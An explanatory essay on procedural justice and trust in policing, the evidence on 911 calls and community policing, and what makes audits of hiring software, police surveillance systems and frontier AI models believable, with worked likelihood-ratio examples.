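The pharmacists in the Los Angeles barbershops earned trust through conduct that their patients could see. Police officers also deal with people face to face, and criminologists have a theory about which parts of an officer's conduct matter most. The psychologist Tom Tyler set it out in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, then interviewed about half of them again a year later. He concluded that people judge police and courts more by whether the process was fair, which researchers call procedural justice, than by whether they got the result they wanted.

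According to Tyler, people feel a process is fair when they can give their side before the officer decides, and when they think she applies the same rules to everyone, treats them with respect, and is trying to do right by them. Suppose an officer stops a driver for a broken tail light, asks if he knew about it, explains that she is stopping every car with a broken light that night, and tells him which garage is open late. The fine is the same as if she had shouted at him, but he will probably think better of the police.

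Tyler's theory is that fair treatment leads people to see the police as legitimate, which makes them more willing to obey the law, report crimes and give evidence. *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* (Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand, 2019) defines legitimacy as the belief that an institution has the authority to tell people what to do and to expect their cooperation. If Tyler is right, a police force can win cooperation by treating people fairly, even if it doesn't cut crime.

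Most of the evidence that fair treatment leads people to respect the police, and that respect leads them to help, comes from surveys. In these, people who say the police treated them fairly also say they would help the police. Cause and effect could be reversed at either step, since a man who already respects the police may remember a stop as fair when someone else would remember it as humiliating. What people say they would do is also a poor guide to what they do. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) cites a survey in which 93% of Black and 90% of white respondents said they would report a burglary, though only 35% of the Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, against 60% of the white respondents.

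### Emergency calls after police violence

Desmond and his colleagues therefore counted real calls. In October 2004 off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, after accusing him of stealing a badge at a party. The city learned of it in February 2005, when the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel printed a photograph of his swollen face. The researchers analysed 911 calls reporting crimes in 596 neighbourhoods of about 1,000 people each. They estimated how many calls people made after the story and compared this with the number expected from the earlier trend, allowing for the season and recorded crime.

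They concluded that the story led to about 22,200 fewer calls to the police in a year when residents made about 110,000. More than half of the drop was in Black neighbourhoods, where it lasted over a year. Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trusting the police, did not fall. Crime calls from Black neighbourhoods also did not fall in the weeks after the beating, before the newspaper reported it. Calls fell after news of another beating in Milwaukee and of the police shooting of Sean Bell in New York, but not after an officer killed Oscar Grant in Oakland.

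Michael Zoorob's *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020) traced the main result to an outlier in the last week of the data, 47 weeks after the story. The original model fitted a curve to the weeks after the story, so an outlier at the end also changed the curve's height in earlier weeks. When Zoorob dropped that week, the same analysis showed no significant fall in calls. He also found no fall using other methods, whether in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole, and the raw counts were steady around the date of the story.

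Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, accepted the point about the last week and removed that week. They argued that steady calls could still hide a decline, because the story broke in February, when crime is lowest, and crime then rose with the temperature while calls did not. When they controlled for weekly temperature, calls fell below the expected level and returned to it within a few months. This is a reasonable reply, but the finding now depends on a control they added after seeing the problem. If the effect lasted only a few months, the number of calls lost was also presumably well below 22,200.

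Most recorded crimes were recorded because someone called, so nobody knows how many crimes people could have reported. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, tried to get around this problem by using the microphones that many American cities have installed to detect gunfire. The microphones register a shot whether or not anyone calls. They are also police surveillance equipment, and cities have placed them disproportionately in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

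Ang and colleagues divided the number of 911 calls by the number of detected gunshots in 13 cities. After a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, this ratio fell by more than half and stayed low for the rest of the year. But detected shots more than doubled in the following weeks. Most 911 calls have nothing to do with gunfire, so a doubling of shots would halve the ratio even if people kept calling as before. The researchers partly address this problem by looking only at calls about gunshots. Those calls rose for about four weeks, then dropped quickly and stayed down. The researchers also used a national survey of crime victims. People victimised after the murder were more likely than earlier victims of similar crimes to say they had not gone to the police because they mistrusted the police or feared harassment. The survey is the most convincing evidence because the victims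 gave their own reasons.

### Avoiding institutions that keep records

People who fear the police may also avoid other institutions that could pass information to the police. *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) analysed two national surveys that have followed Americans since they were teenagers in the 1990s, one with 15,170 people and the other with 8,894. People who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or jailed were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, but no less likely to take part in religious or civic groups.

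The comparison with churches and volunteer groups is central to Brayne's argument. If contact with the police simply made people withdrawn, they should also stay away from church. Hospitals, banks, employers and schools have to keep formal records on people, and churches mostly don't, so she suggests that people are avoiding the records. She calls this "system avoidance".

Some of these people had good reason to worry. Under Operation Talon, people with outstanding warrants got phone calls asking them to come to the welfare office, supposedly because of a problem with their food stamps or a bonus they were due. A sheriff's officer arrested them when they arrived. The programme led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006. Like the vaccination ruse in Abbottabad, it used a real service as bait, and anyone who heard about it had reason to distrust calls from the welfare office. Brayne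 also cites research on welfare recipients who avoided banks because they feared that officials would check their accounts, even in states that did not ask for bank records.

Practical barriers are another possible explanation for Brayne's findings. Hospitals, banks and employers keep records that churches don't, but they also ask for identity documents, insurance, minimum balances or a clean criminal record, and someone just out of prison may lack all of these. Denver, Navarro and Brunson (2026), in *Bounded Engagement and Institutional Interdependency*, interviewed 97 formerly incarcerated adults in Massachusetts for between 90 minutes and three hours each. Almost all of them dealt with at least one of the institutions they were asked about (banks, health care and formal employers). Those who did not usually blamed costs and bureaucracy. A few stayed away to hide, typically from an employer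 who would have to dock their wages, and they avoided only that institution.

These interviews probably understate avoidance. The researchers recruited 42 of the 97 participants through a city office that helps former prisoners, and they held every interview on a university campus and recorded it. People who avoid institutions that keep records are the least likely to accept such an invitation. Massachusetts also takes on much of the paperwork for health insurance, so fewer people there go without care for practical reasons. But the interviewers could ask people why they stayed away, which was not possible with Brayne's surveys, and in most cases the reason was not fear.

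Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used one of the same surveys as Brayne and found that avoidance is not specific to men of colour. According to The Society Pages, police contact was associated with less use of medical care and banks in every racial group, but also with more activism. The same person may therefore avoid some institutions while becoming more involved in activism.

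As with vaccination, fear and practical obstacles can both keep people away, but they need different remedies. Simpler forms would help most of the people Denver and colleagues met, but not someone who thinks the clinic's computer system shares data with the police.

### A ten-minute visit in New Haven

Peyton and colleagues tested whether a single friendly contact with an officer changes what people think of the police. They invited 49,757 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to take part in what looked like a general survey about the city, and 2,013 did. They randomly chose half of the households for a visit. A uniformed officer knocked, said at once that nobody was in trouble, and talked with the residents for about ten minutes about policing and the neighbourhood, asking for their views. The officer left a business card with a handwritten mobile number. Officers reached 412 of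 the 1,007 people in the chosen households.

Three days later, people the officers reached rated the police about 7 points higher because of the visit, on a 100-point scale that combined legitimacy, performance and willingness to cooperate and comply. The gap between white and Black respondents before the trial was 5 points. Averaged over everyone due a visit, including those the officers missed, the gain was roughly 3 points. Among people they reached, the gain was about 11 points for Black residents and 6 for white residents, and it was largest for those who started with the lowest opinion of the police. A smaller effect remained after 21 days, when the money for surveys ran out.

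This is better evidence for Tyler's first link than any survey, because chance decided who got a visit. The evidence for the second link is weaker, since the researchers asked people whether they would cooperate but did not check whether they did. The sample also leaves out a group that matters a great deal here, people whom the police might hand over for deportation, because only citizens can register to vote. About 96% of invited voters did not take part.

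### Community policing in six countries

Larger trials of friendly policing have been disappointing. Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, worked with police forces in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. They randomly assigned some areas to more community policing, adapted to each place, and left others unchanged. The programmes reached about 9 million people. Taken together, they did not improve trust in the police or cooperation with them, or reduce crime.

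The forces were inconsistent in adopting the practices they had agreed to, according to Kuipers's summary of the trials, *The Effects of Community Policing on Trust in Police and Crime*. In New Haven, an app on each officer's phone recorded every visit, so the researchers knew who had received one. They also surveyed those people within weeks of the visit, whereas many residents of a large district may never notice that its police have a new programme.

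Blair and colleagues suggest that incremental reforms like these may succeed only after structural changes to the police. Blair told Research Live's *On the beat* that researchers should test whether community policing would work with better tools for holding police accountable and incentives for officers to respond to people's concerns. He also warned against exporting practices from the United States and Britain to very different places.

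### Training officers to be fair

Efforts to teach officers procedural justice have had mixed results in trials. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues gave officers at randomly chosen drink-driving checkpoints a script based on Tyler's ideas, and drivers there left with a better opinion of the police than drivers at ordinary checkpoints. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers who got the new treatment were less satisfied than the others. The Scottish researchers later blamed poor communication inside the force, which had left some officers resenting the exercise.

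The Chicago police trained more than 8,000 officers in stages, and a 2020 analysis that Tyler co-wrote estimated that the training reduced complaints and use of force. He and his colleagues then found a statistical problem that had inflated the estimates. Their corrected analysis found suggestive evidence that the training reduced use of force, but no reliable evidence that it reduced complaints.

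The most informative training trial covered high-crime spots in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. David Weisburd and colleagues reported in 2022 that officers with intensive training in procedural justice behaved more fairly when observers watched them, and made far fewer arrests than officers at comparable spots without the training. Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the comparison spots. Residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate.

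In New Haven, opinions of the police improved after a visit from officers, although the visit did not change how the department enforced the law. In the three-city trial, officers' conduct improved, but residents' belief in the officers' legitimacy barely changed. Residents' trust could therefore rise without the police doing much to deserve it, or lag long behind improvements in police conduct.

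### Washington's body cameras

Body cameras are meant to change conduct directly, because officers who know they are on film may behave better. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, tested this with 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C. Starting in 2015, the city gave cameras to 1,189 of them, chosen at random. Officers mostly kept to their assigned groups. Those assigned cameras averaged about 665 uploaded videos a year each, and the others averaged 14, because a few got cameras anyway.

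The cameras made no detectable difference to use of force or complaints. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year with cameras, but the uncertainty range was from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Public complaints were also slightly higher, though not significantly. When New York's police force tried cameras in only some precincts, telephone surveys found no significant difference in what residents thought of the police.

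Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for why the cameras had no measurable effect. Officers without cameras often answered calls alongside officers who had them, so the cameras might have improved everyone's behaviour, but neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have been restraining officers, but the cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer people film. Although the researchers could not see unreported force, they thought it unlikely that cameras would greatly reduce it while leaving reported force unchanged.

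It is also possible that cameras don't work as a deterrent by themselves. The trial varied which officers wore cameras, but not who watched the footage or what happened to an officer whose footage looked bad. An officer who thinks nobody will look has little reason to change. The same doubt applies to any AI system whose supplier promises to log every search. A trial that randomly assigned the reviewing as well as the recording would be useful.

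### Politeness and legal estrangement

A police force could copy New Haven's friendly door-to-door visits and change nothing else. Researchers have long worried about this, and the psychologist Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because it can make people content with bad decisions. The men in the Tuskegee study trusted Nurse Rivers, who might well have met Tyler's criteria for procedural fairness better than many honest doctors.

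One of Peyton and colleagues' own results shows how this could happen. Before the visits, 95% of respondents supported the department's body cameras, which serve as a check on officers. Three days after a visit, support was slightly lower, though the drop had disappeared by day 21. The visits, which improved people's views of the police, also raised support for hiring 10% more officers.

A visit from a polite officer is fair evidence about how she will behave if you call her, but almost none about whether the department shares its camera data with immigration agents, because a dishonest department can send polite officers too. The trial measured residents' attitudes and not the department's behavior, so it couldn't show whether their new opinion was more accurate than their old one.

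The legal scholar Monica Bell makes a broader criticism in *Police Reform and the Dismantling of Legal Estrangement* (2017). She argues that many poor Black Americans see the law as something that places them outside society. She calls this legal estrangement, a term that covers both the feeling and the real conditions behind it. Part of it comes from officers treating people unfairly, which more courteous policing could fix. Part comes from what happens to others, as when someone in Milwaukee who has never met a bad officer sees the photograph of Frank Jude. The rest comes from laws and policies that leave some neighbourhoods with worse protection than others, however courteous the officers are. She wants reform to aim at including people in society, not just getting them to comply.

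Bell's account of estrangement allows for people who still call the police. In earlier interviews, she found that poor Black mothers in Washington distrusted the police in general but relied on them in some situations. If so, even a perfect count of 911 calls would be a poor measure of estrangement, because a woman with a violent man at her door may call the police as the fastest help available, even if she distrusts them.

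Peyton and colleagues concede much of this. They write that friendly contact is "no panacea" for brutality, corruption and racial bias, and that better relations are necessary for just policing but not sufficient. Defenders of procedural justice can also point to the three-city trial, where training led to fewer arrests, a material change in people's lives as well as a change of tone. And respectful treatment has value even if it teaches people nothing about the department, because people dislike being shouted at during a traffic stop.

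These replies work for policing on foot but don't help much with licence plate readers. A driver whose plate is scanned has no chance to tell her side, so the police can be fair to her only through the rules for handling the data.

### The sheriff, the FBI and police AI

When people can't observe how a system treats them, they may judge it by who runs it. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, *Public Administration Review*, 2025) tested this in a survey experiment with 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each person read a short description of an AI tool that a police agency was considering. The researchers randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff or the FBI, and whether the tool would predict where crime was likely or search the agency's own cases for misconduct by officers. In half the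 versions, the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version mentioned that critics feared errors and loss of privacy.

People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes for it and to share their personal data. Support for the plan hardly differed and was slightly negative for both, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI. The preference for the sheriff came mostly from Republicans, while strong Democrats trusted the two about equally. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so a voter's trust in the sheriff may reflect party loyalty as much as familiarity.

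On average, it made no difference whether the AI would watch the public or the police. Relative to other respondents, Black respondents were less supportive of predicting crime than of detecting misconduct, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was one of four outcomes, and the other three (trust, taxes and data) showed no such difference. With four independent tests, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is about 19%. So the experiment gives only slight evidence that Black Americans object more to predictive policing. It also doesn't show which agency Black respondents would prefer, because the researchers did not report the sheriff and FBI comparison by race. They weighted the sample to resemble likely voters, which again leaves out non-citizens.

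Surveyed communities may also have less settled views than either officials or activists assume. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (2026) reports that in a 2025 University of Michigan survey of more than 2,100 Detroit residents, 41% were neutral or unsure about whether AI's benefits to society outweigh its risks. How the city uses its first few AI systems could matter a lot to people who haven't made up their minds.

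The most worrying result in the experiment by Schiff and colleagues is that people's trust did not change when the agency said it lacked the expertise to use AI, even though competence is part of being trustworthy. Perhaps people gave it credit for honesty, which would be good news for agencies that want to admit their limits, or perhaps they barely noticed one sentence in a short description. Either way, people did not trust an agency that was ready to use AI any more than one that said it was not, so someone with the skill to tell the difference would have to check.

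## What makes an audit believable

A skilled outsider can check things that a resident can't, such as a camera network's search logs, sharing settings or software. An audit is independent if the audited body neither controls the auditor nor can punish them for a bad result. Much of what companies call auditing does not meet that definition. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by a developer's own staff, by contractors the developer pays, and by people with no contract with the developer, such as journalists, researchers, regulators and affected communities.

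The hypothetical audit in the earlier table passed 90% of trustworthy bodies and 30% of untrustworthy ones, which gave a pass a likelihood ratio of 3. Real audits don't come with these percentages, so a resident has to estimate them from who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor had to find out, could see, and published, and whether anyone has to act on a bad result.

The most evidence on these points comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that screen applicants with such software must have it tested for race and sex bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use it. These audits have run into most of the problems that an audit of police cameras would face, even though hiring software is not a surveillance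 system.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

New York's law leaves the employer to hire the auditor. Research on financial auditing suggests this is a problem. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), accountants tend to produce lower-quality audits when the client seems willing to buy other services from them later. The paper also criticises a "cooperative audit" in which Pymetrics, a hiring software company, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask.

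An auditor who hopes for next year's contract can favor the client without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope or giving it the benefit of the doubt in a few close cases. Either makes unsound systems more likely to pass, while sound systems pass about as often as before, so a pass becomes weaker evidence that a system is sound.

A client can also hire several auditors and publish only a favourable report. Suppose a company with an unsound system quietly hires up to three, one after another, until one passes it. If each auditor has a 30% chance of passing the system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A sound system would almost certainly get a pass too. Because the public sees only the favourable report, its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5. The report would raise a resident's belief that the system is sound from 0.37 to 0.47, whereas a single honest audit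 would have raised it to 0.64.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several protections against company influence over auditors of the most capable AI models. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between the industry and auditing. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A simple addition would be a public register in which a company records each audit before it begins, so that the public would know about audits the company chose not to publish.

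### The question the auditor answers

New York's auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from that group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

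The city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, so anyone who says a tool "passed" is using their own pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when race or sex data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had declared a failure. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the analysis.

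The published numbers were less favorable than the verdicts. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, so readers will learn more from the ratios than from the word "passed."

Even a good ratio may not show whether a particular employer selects applicants fairly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision. The law also lets auditors pool data from many employers, and an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same analyses of tools from one vendor, HireVue. But employers choose their own cut-off scores, so a tool that selects Black and white applicants at equal rates at one company may not do so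 at another.

A rejected applicant wants to know how one particular employer used the tool. An audit that pools data from several employers may provide almost no evidence about that, however honest the auditor was. The law doesn't require auditors to look at disability, age or pregnancy, and it lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, published audits often have no figures for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

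### What the auditor can see

An auditor of police cameras can rarely review every search, so she takes a sample. If 1% of a department's searches are improper and she draws 12 at random, she has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of catching at least one improper search. With 300 searches, the chance is about 95%.

The table shows how much a clean result would reassure the resident who was at 0.37 after a broken promise. It assumes that a trustworthy department has no improper searches and always passes, and that 1% of an untrustworthy department's searches are improper.

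| Random searches checked | Chance of catching a violation | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 39% | 1.65 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 95% | 20 | 0.92 |

After a clean check of 300 searches, even her neighbour, who risks deportation and has a threshold of 0.9, could rely on the department. But that assumes the auditor recognises improper searches. An officer looking for his ex-wife will type something like "stolen vehicle" as his reason. If the auditor recognises only one improper search in ten, checking 300 searches would expose the department about 26% of the time, and a clean result raises the resident's confidence only to 0.44. To do better, the auditor would have to compare each search with its case file, so she needs access to the files as well as the log.

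Samples are also bad at ruling out rare abuses. If one search in 10,000 is improper, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time, and one search may be enough to find a woman who has crossed a state line for an abortion. A computer can sometimes check every record. In Mountain View, for example, police could compare the agencies they had approved with those that had searched.

The same arithmetic applies to sampling agencies. The Illinois secretary of state audited 12 of them. If a fifth of all agencies have a problem, 12 chosen at random will include at least one of them about 93% of the time, so a small sample is enough to expose a widespread problem. It is much less useful for showing that no agency has the problem, because if only one in a hundred did, a sample of 12 would miss it 89% of the time. A resident whose town was not in the sample still wouldn't know whether her own police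 had the problem.

The calculation is worthless if the department, rather than the auditor, picks the 300 searches. If nobody kept a log, there is nothing to sample, which is why Flock could not say whether the federal searches in Mountain View had returned any plates.

New York's auditors often had poor data. In 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, auditors used invented "test data" in place of data from real applicants. Some produced the scores with a random number generator, and such scores can't show how the tool treats anyone.

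Even real data had gaps, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women get through, for a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 45 out of 150, and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of worst-case calculation for every audit that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They say the worst case is unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

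An auditor also can't examine a system she doesn't know about. A state audit in August 2026 found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but the report still includes only the tools that agencies chose to disclose.

### What the public can read

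To judge a claim that "an independent audit found no problems," a resident needs to know how many records the auditor checked, who chose them, what counted as a violation, and what the auditor left out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that auditors of algorithms often don't have to publish their reports.

New York City requires employers to publish audit results but keeps no central list of them, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching employers' websites. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before they could verify it. The researchers recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, and that the agency keep them all on a public page.

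Some secrecy is legitimate, because a full audit of a police database could reveal the names of victims and suspects. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish a summarised or redacted report and give the full version to their boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This is sensible for trade secrets and security flaws, but someone who distrusts both the company and the regulator will have to take the auditor's word for whatever the public version omits. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing totals that identify nobody, such as "We checked 300 randomly chosen searches against their case files and found four without a matching case."

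### Who has to act on the result

If a city had to turn off its cameras after a failed audit, residents who saw them running could conclude that the cameras hadn't failed. Without that rule, the cameras would be running whether they had passed or failed. The rule also gives a bad department a stronger reason to deceive the auditor, so when an audit has serious consequences, the auditor needs better access.

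In New York, an employer's silence is also uninformative because the law gives employers so much freedom to decide whether it covers their software that an outsider can't tell whether a silent employer has broken it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Only 19 audits had appeared in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

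The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in a December 2025 review the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), written by a law firm for its clients, summarises the findings. The department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also called the city's helpline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

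If all 17 problems were real and each was at a different company, the department cleared at least 16 of the 17 companies that had broken the rules, or 94%. Even if it also cleared every company that had followed them, its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, compared with 1.05 for the bare assurance in the earlier table.

We know this only because somebody repeated the department's work. Brundage and colleagues want a permanent body to do the same for AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A city could test its auditor more cheaply by planting 20 improper searches in her copy of the log and publishing how many she caught. That would give residents a direct estimate of how often she misses improper searches.

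### What people believe about audits

People seem to care about some of these features. In a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, participants thought better of companies that had their AI audited, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. Judging audits by their likelihood ratio would lead to the same ranking.

The most detailed evidence comes from elections. For *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (2023), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues told 2,000 American survey respondents about a presidential election and randomly varied what they added about an audit. Mentioning an audit that confirmed the result did not raise confidence. Adding the size of the counting error, either 0.02% or 1% of votes, slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was accurate and secure.

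In a second experiment, people repeatedly chose which of two counties had the more reliable election. The researchers randomly varied the share of ballots audited, the errors found, who did the audit, what happened to the results, the winner's party and the office. Publishing the results raised confidence most, and keeping them from the public lowered it most. People also preferred larger samples and audits by outside contractors. The number of miscounted ballots found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect, and only the counties with 10 errors did significantly better than average.

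This is encouraging for an honest institution, since admitting a few mistakes in public appears to do it little harm. But every audit in the study confirmed the winner, and 100 errors is not many in an election. Each improper police search may have a victim, so a police department that admitted to 100 of them should not expect the same tolerance.

Republicans and independents preferred outside contractors, but Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues trace the Democrats' lower trust to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican legislators hired outsiders to re-examine the 2020 presidential vote. Democrats appear to have judged the contractors partly by who hired them. A Muslim resident may similarly distrust an audit of police cameras if the police hire a retired FBI agent to do it, even if the agent has no connection to the department.

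Surveys also suggest that Americans don't want companies or the government to oversee AI alone. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults for the research organisation RAND about who should manage increasingly powerful AI. People preferred a partnership between government and business or a partnership of several countries to management by Washington, another country's government, a business, or nobody at all, even though they thought it very important for the United States to lead in AI. Fathom's *New Poll* reports that support for independent expertise holds across parties and age groups, and when pollsters mention the costs. Fathom is a non-profit that works on AI governance, and one of its staff is among Brundage's co-authors.

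None of these studies has published results for the communities that governments have watched. Jaffe and colleagues break down their results only by party, and the published summaries of the others give no figures by race, religion or immigration status. Their samples could include only small numbers of Muslims or undocumented immigrants anyway. An experiment could recruit several hundred people from one such community and vary who hired the auditor and what the auditor published. It would cost little compared with the AI systems being audited.

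### Audits of frontier models

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models are starting to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must also have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White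 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The companies will choose these auditors, and the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but anyone can read the accord and see that these definitions are missing. She adds that readers should question the objectivity of a firm that audits safeguards it helped to design.

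Even excellent auditors would still be checking whether a model does what its designers intended. Border agents got access to Illinois cameras through a pilot programme that Flock had set up for them, so the software was doing what the company intended. An auditor asking the accord's question could have passed it, and that pass would have given a resident no evidence about who was searching for her car.

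Brundage and colleagues propose much more thorough audits that would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do this. Because an update can make a report misleading within days, audit results would lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold. Such a rule could have helped Mountain View's residents, because a camera setting can change the day after an audit.

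The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI; theft of models or user data; and social harms such as addiction. A government agency's lawful use of a model to compile files on immigrants doesn't clearly fall under any of these. It might count as misuse, but the agency would be a paying customer acting within its contract. Brundage and colleagues mostly describe the people who need assurance as users, investors, insurers and policymakers, though they also mention "other affected parties".

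However, their auditors would also check whether companies' own safety claims are true, which could include claims about how models are used. OpenAI has said publicly that the Pentagon cannot use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. An auditor could ask for the contract and the records of what the classifiers flagged, and report whether they support that claim. The auditor would need a security clearance, and the public would see only a summary. But a summary by someone outside OpenAI and the Pentagon would still be better evidence than either has offered so far.

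Auditors with good access sometimes report bad news about AI companies. This year, for example, outside testers found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

An auditor studying how an AI model is used would work at the police department or federal agency, not at the AI company, and would examine searches, case files and sharing settings. Hartmann and colleagues cite one example, a study of how police use face recognition. Such audits are harder to arrange than audits of the model itself, because a company can let auditors into its own laboratory but usually can't give them access to its customers' files.

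### Affected people as auditors

Members of a surveilled community can improve an audit by noticing what others miss. Where an auditor reading a log might see 40 ordinary searches of cars on one street, someone from the neighbourhood might notice that all 40 took place outside a mosque at lunchtime on Fridays. If their help raised the share of improper searches that the auditor recognised from one in ten to one in two, a clean result from 300 searches would bring the resident's confidence to 0.72 instead of 0.44.

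Some activists will be biased against the system, as officials may object, but that bias makes their approval more valuable. Suppose a hostile auditor passes only half of the trustworthy departments and 5% of the untrustworthy ones. A pass from her has a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise the resident's probability that the department is trustworthy from 0.37 to 0.85. A failure would be weak evidence, because she fails most departments anyway. A city that is confident in its cameras might therefore do well to invite its harshest critics to audit them, as long as it can publish its reply.

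Giving auditors access is difficult because a log that shows police searches also shows where other people drove. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers some access to data from the largest online platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society groups no such right for AI systems. These researchers and groups usually have to test a system from the outside or rely on what the operator chooses to show them.

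Professional auditors can also consult affected people. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review process with interview questions for everyone involved in a system, including the communities it affects. The researchers tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then asked six experts for their opinions. The process revealed problems specific to each system, but the researchers did not test whether people waiting for housing would believe the resulting report. Interviewing people gives them less influence than letting them choose the questions. If the auditor asks only whether the housing tool is accurate, an applicant who thinks it shouldn't exist can do little with that view.

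### Auditing a system that should not exist

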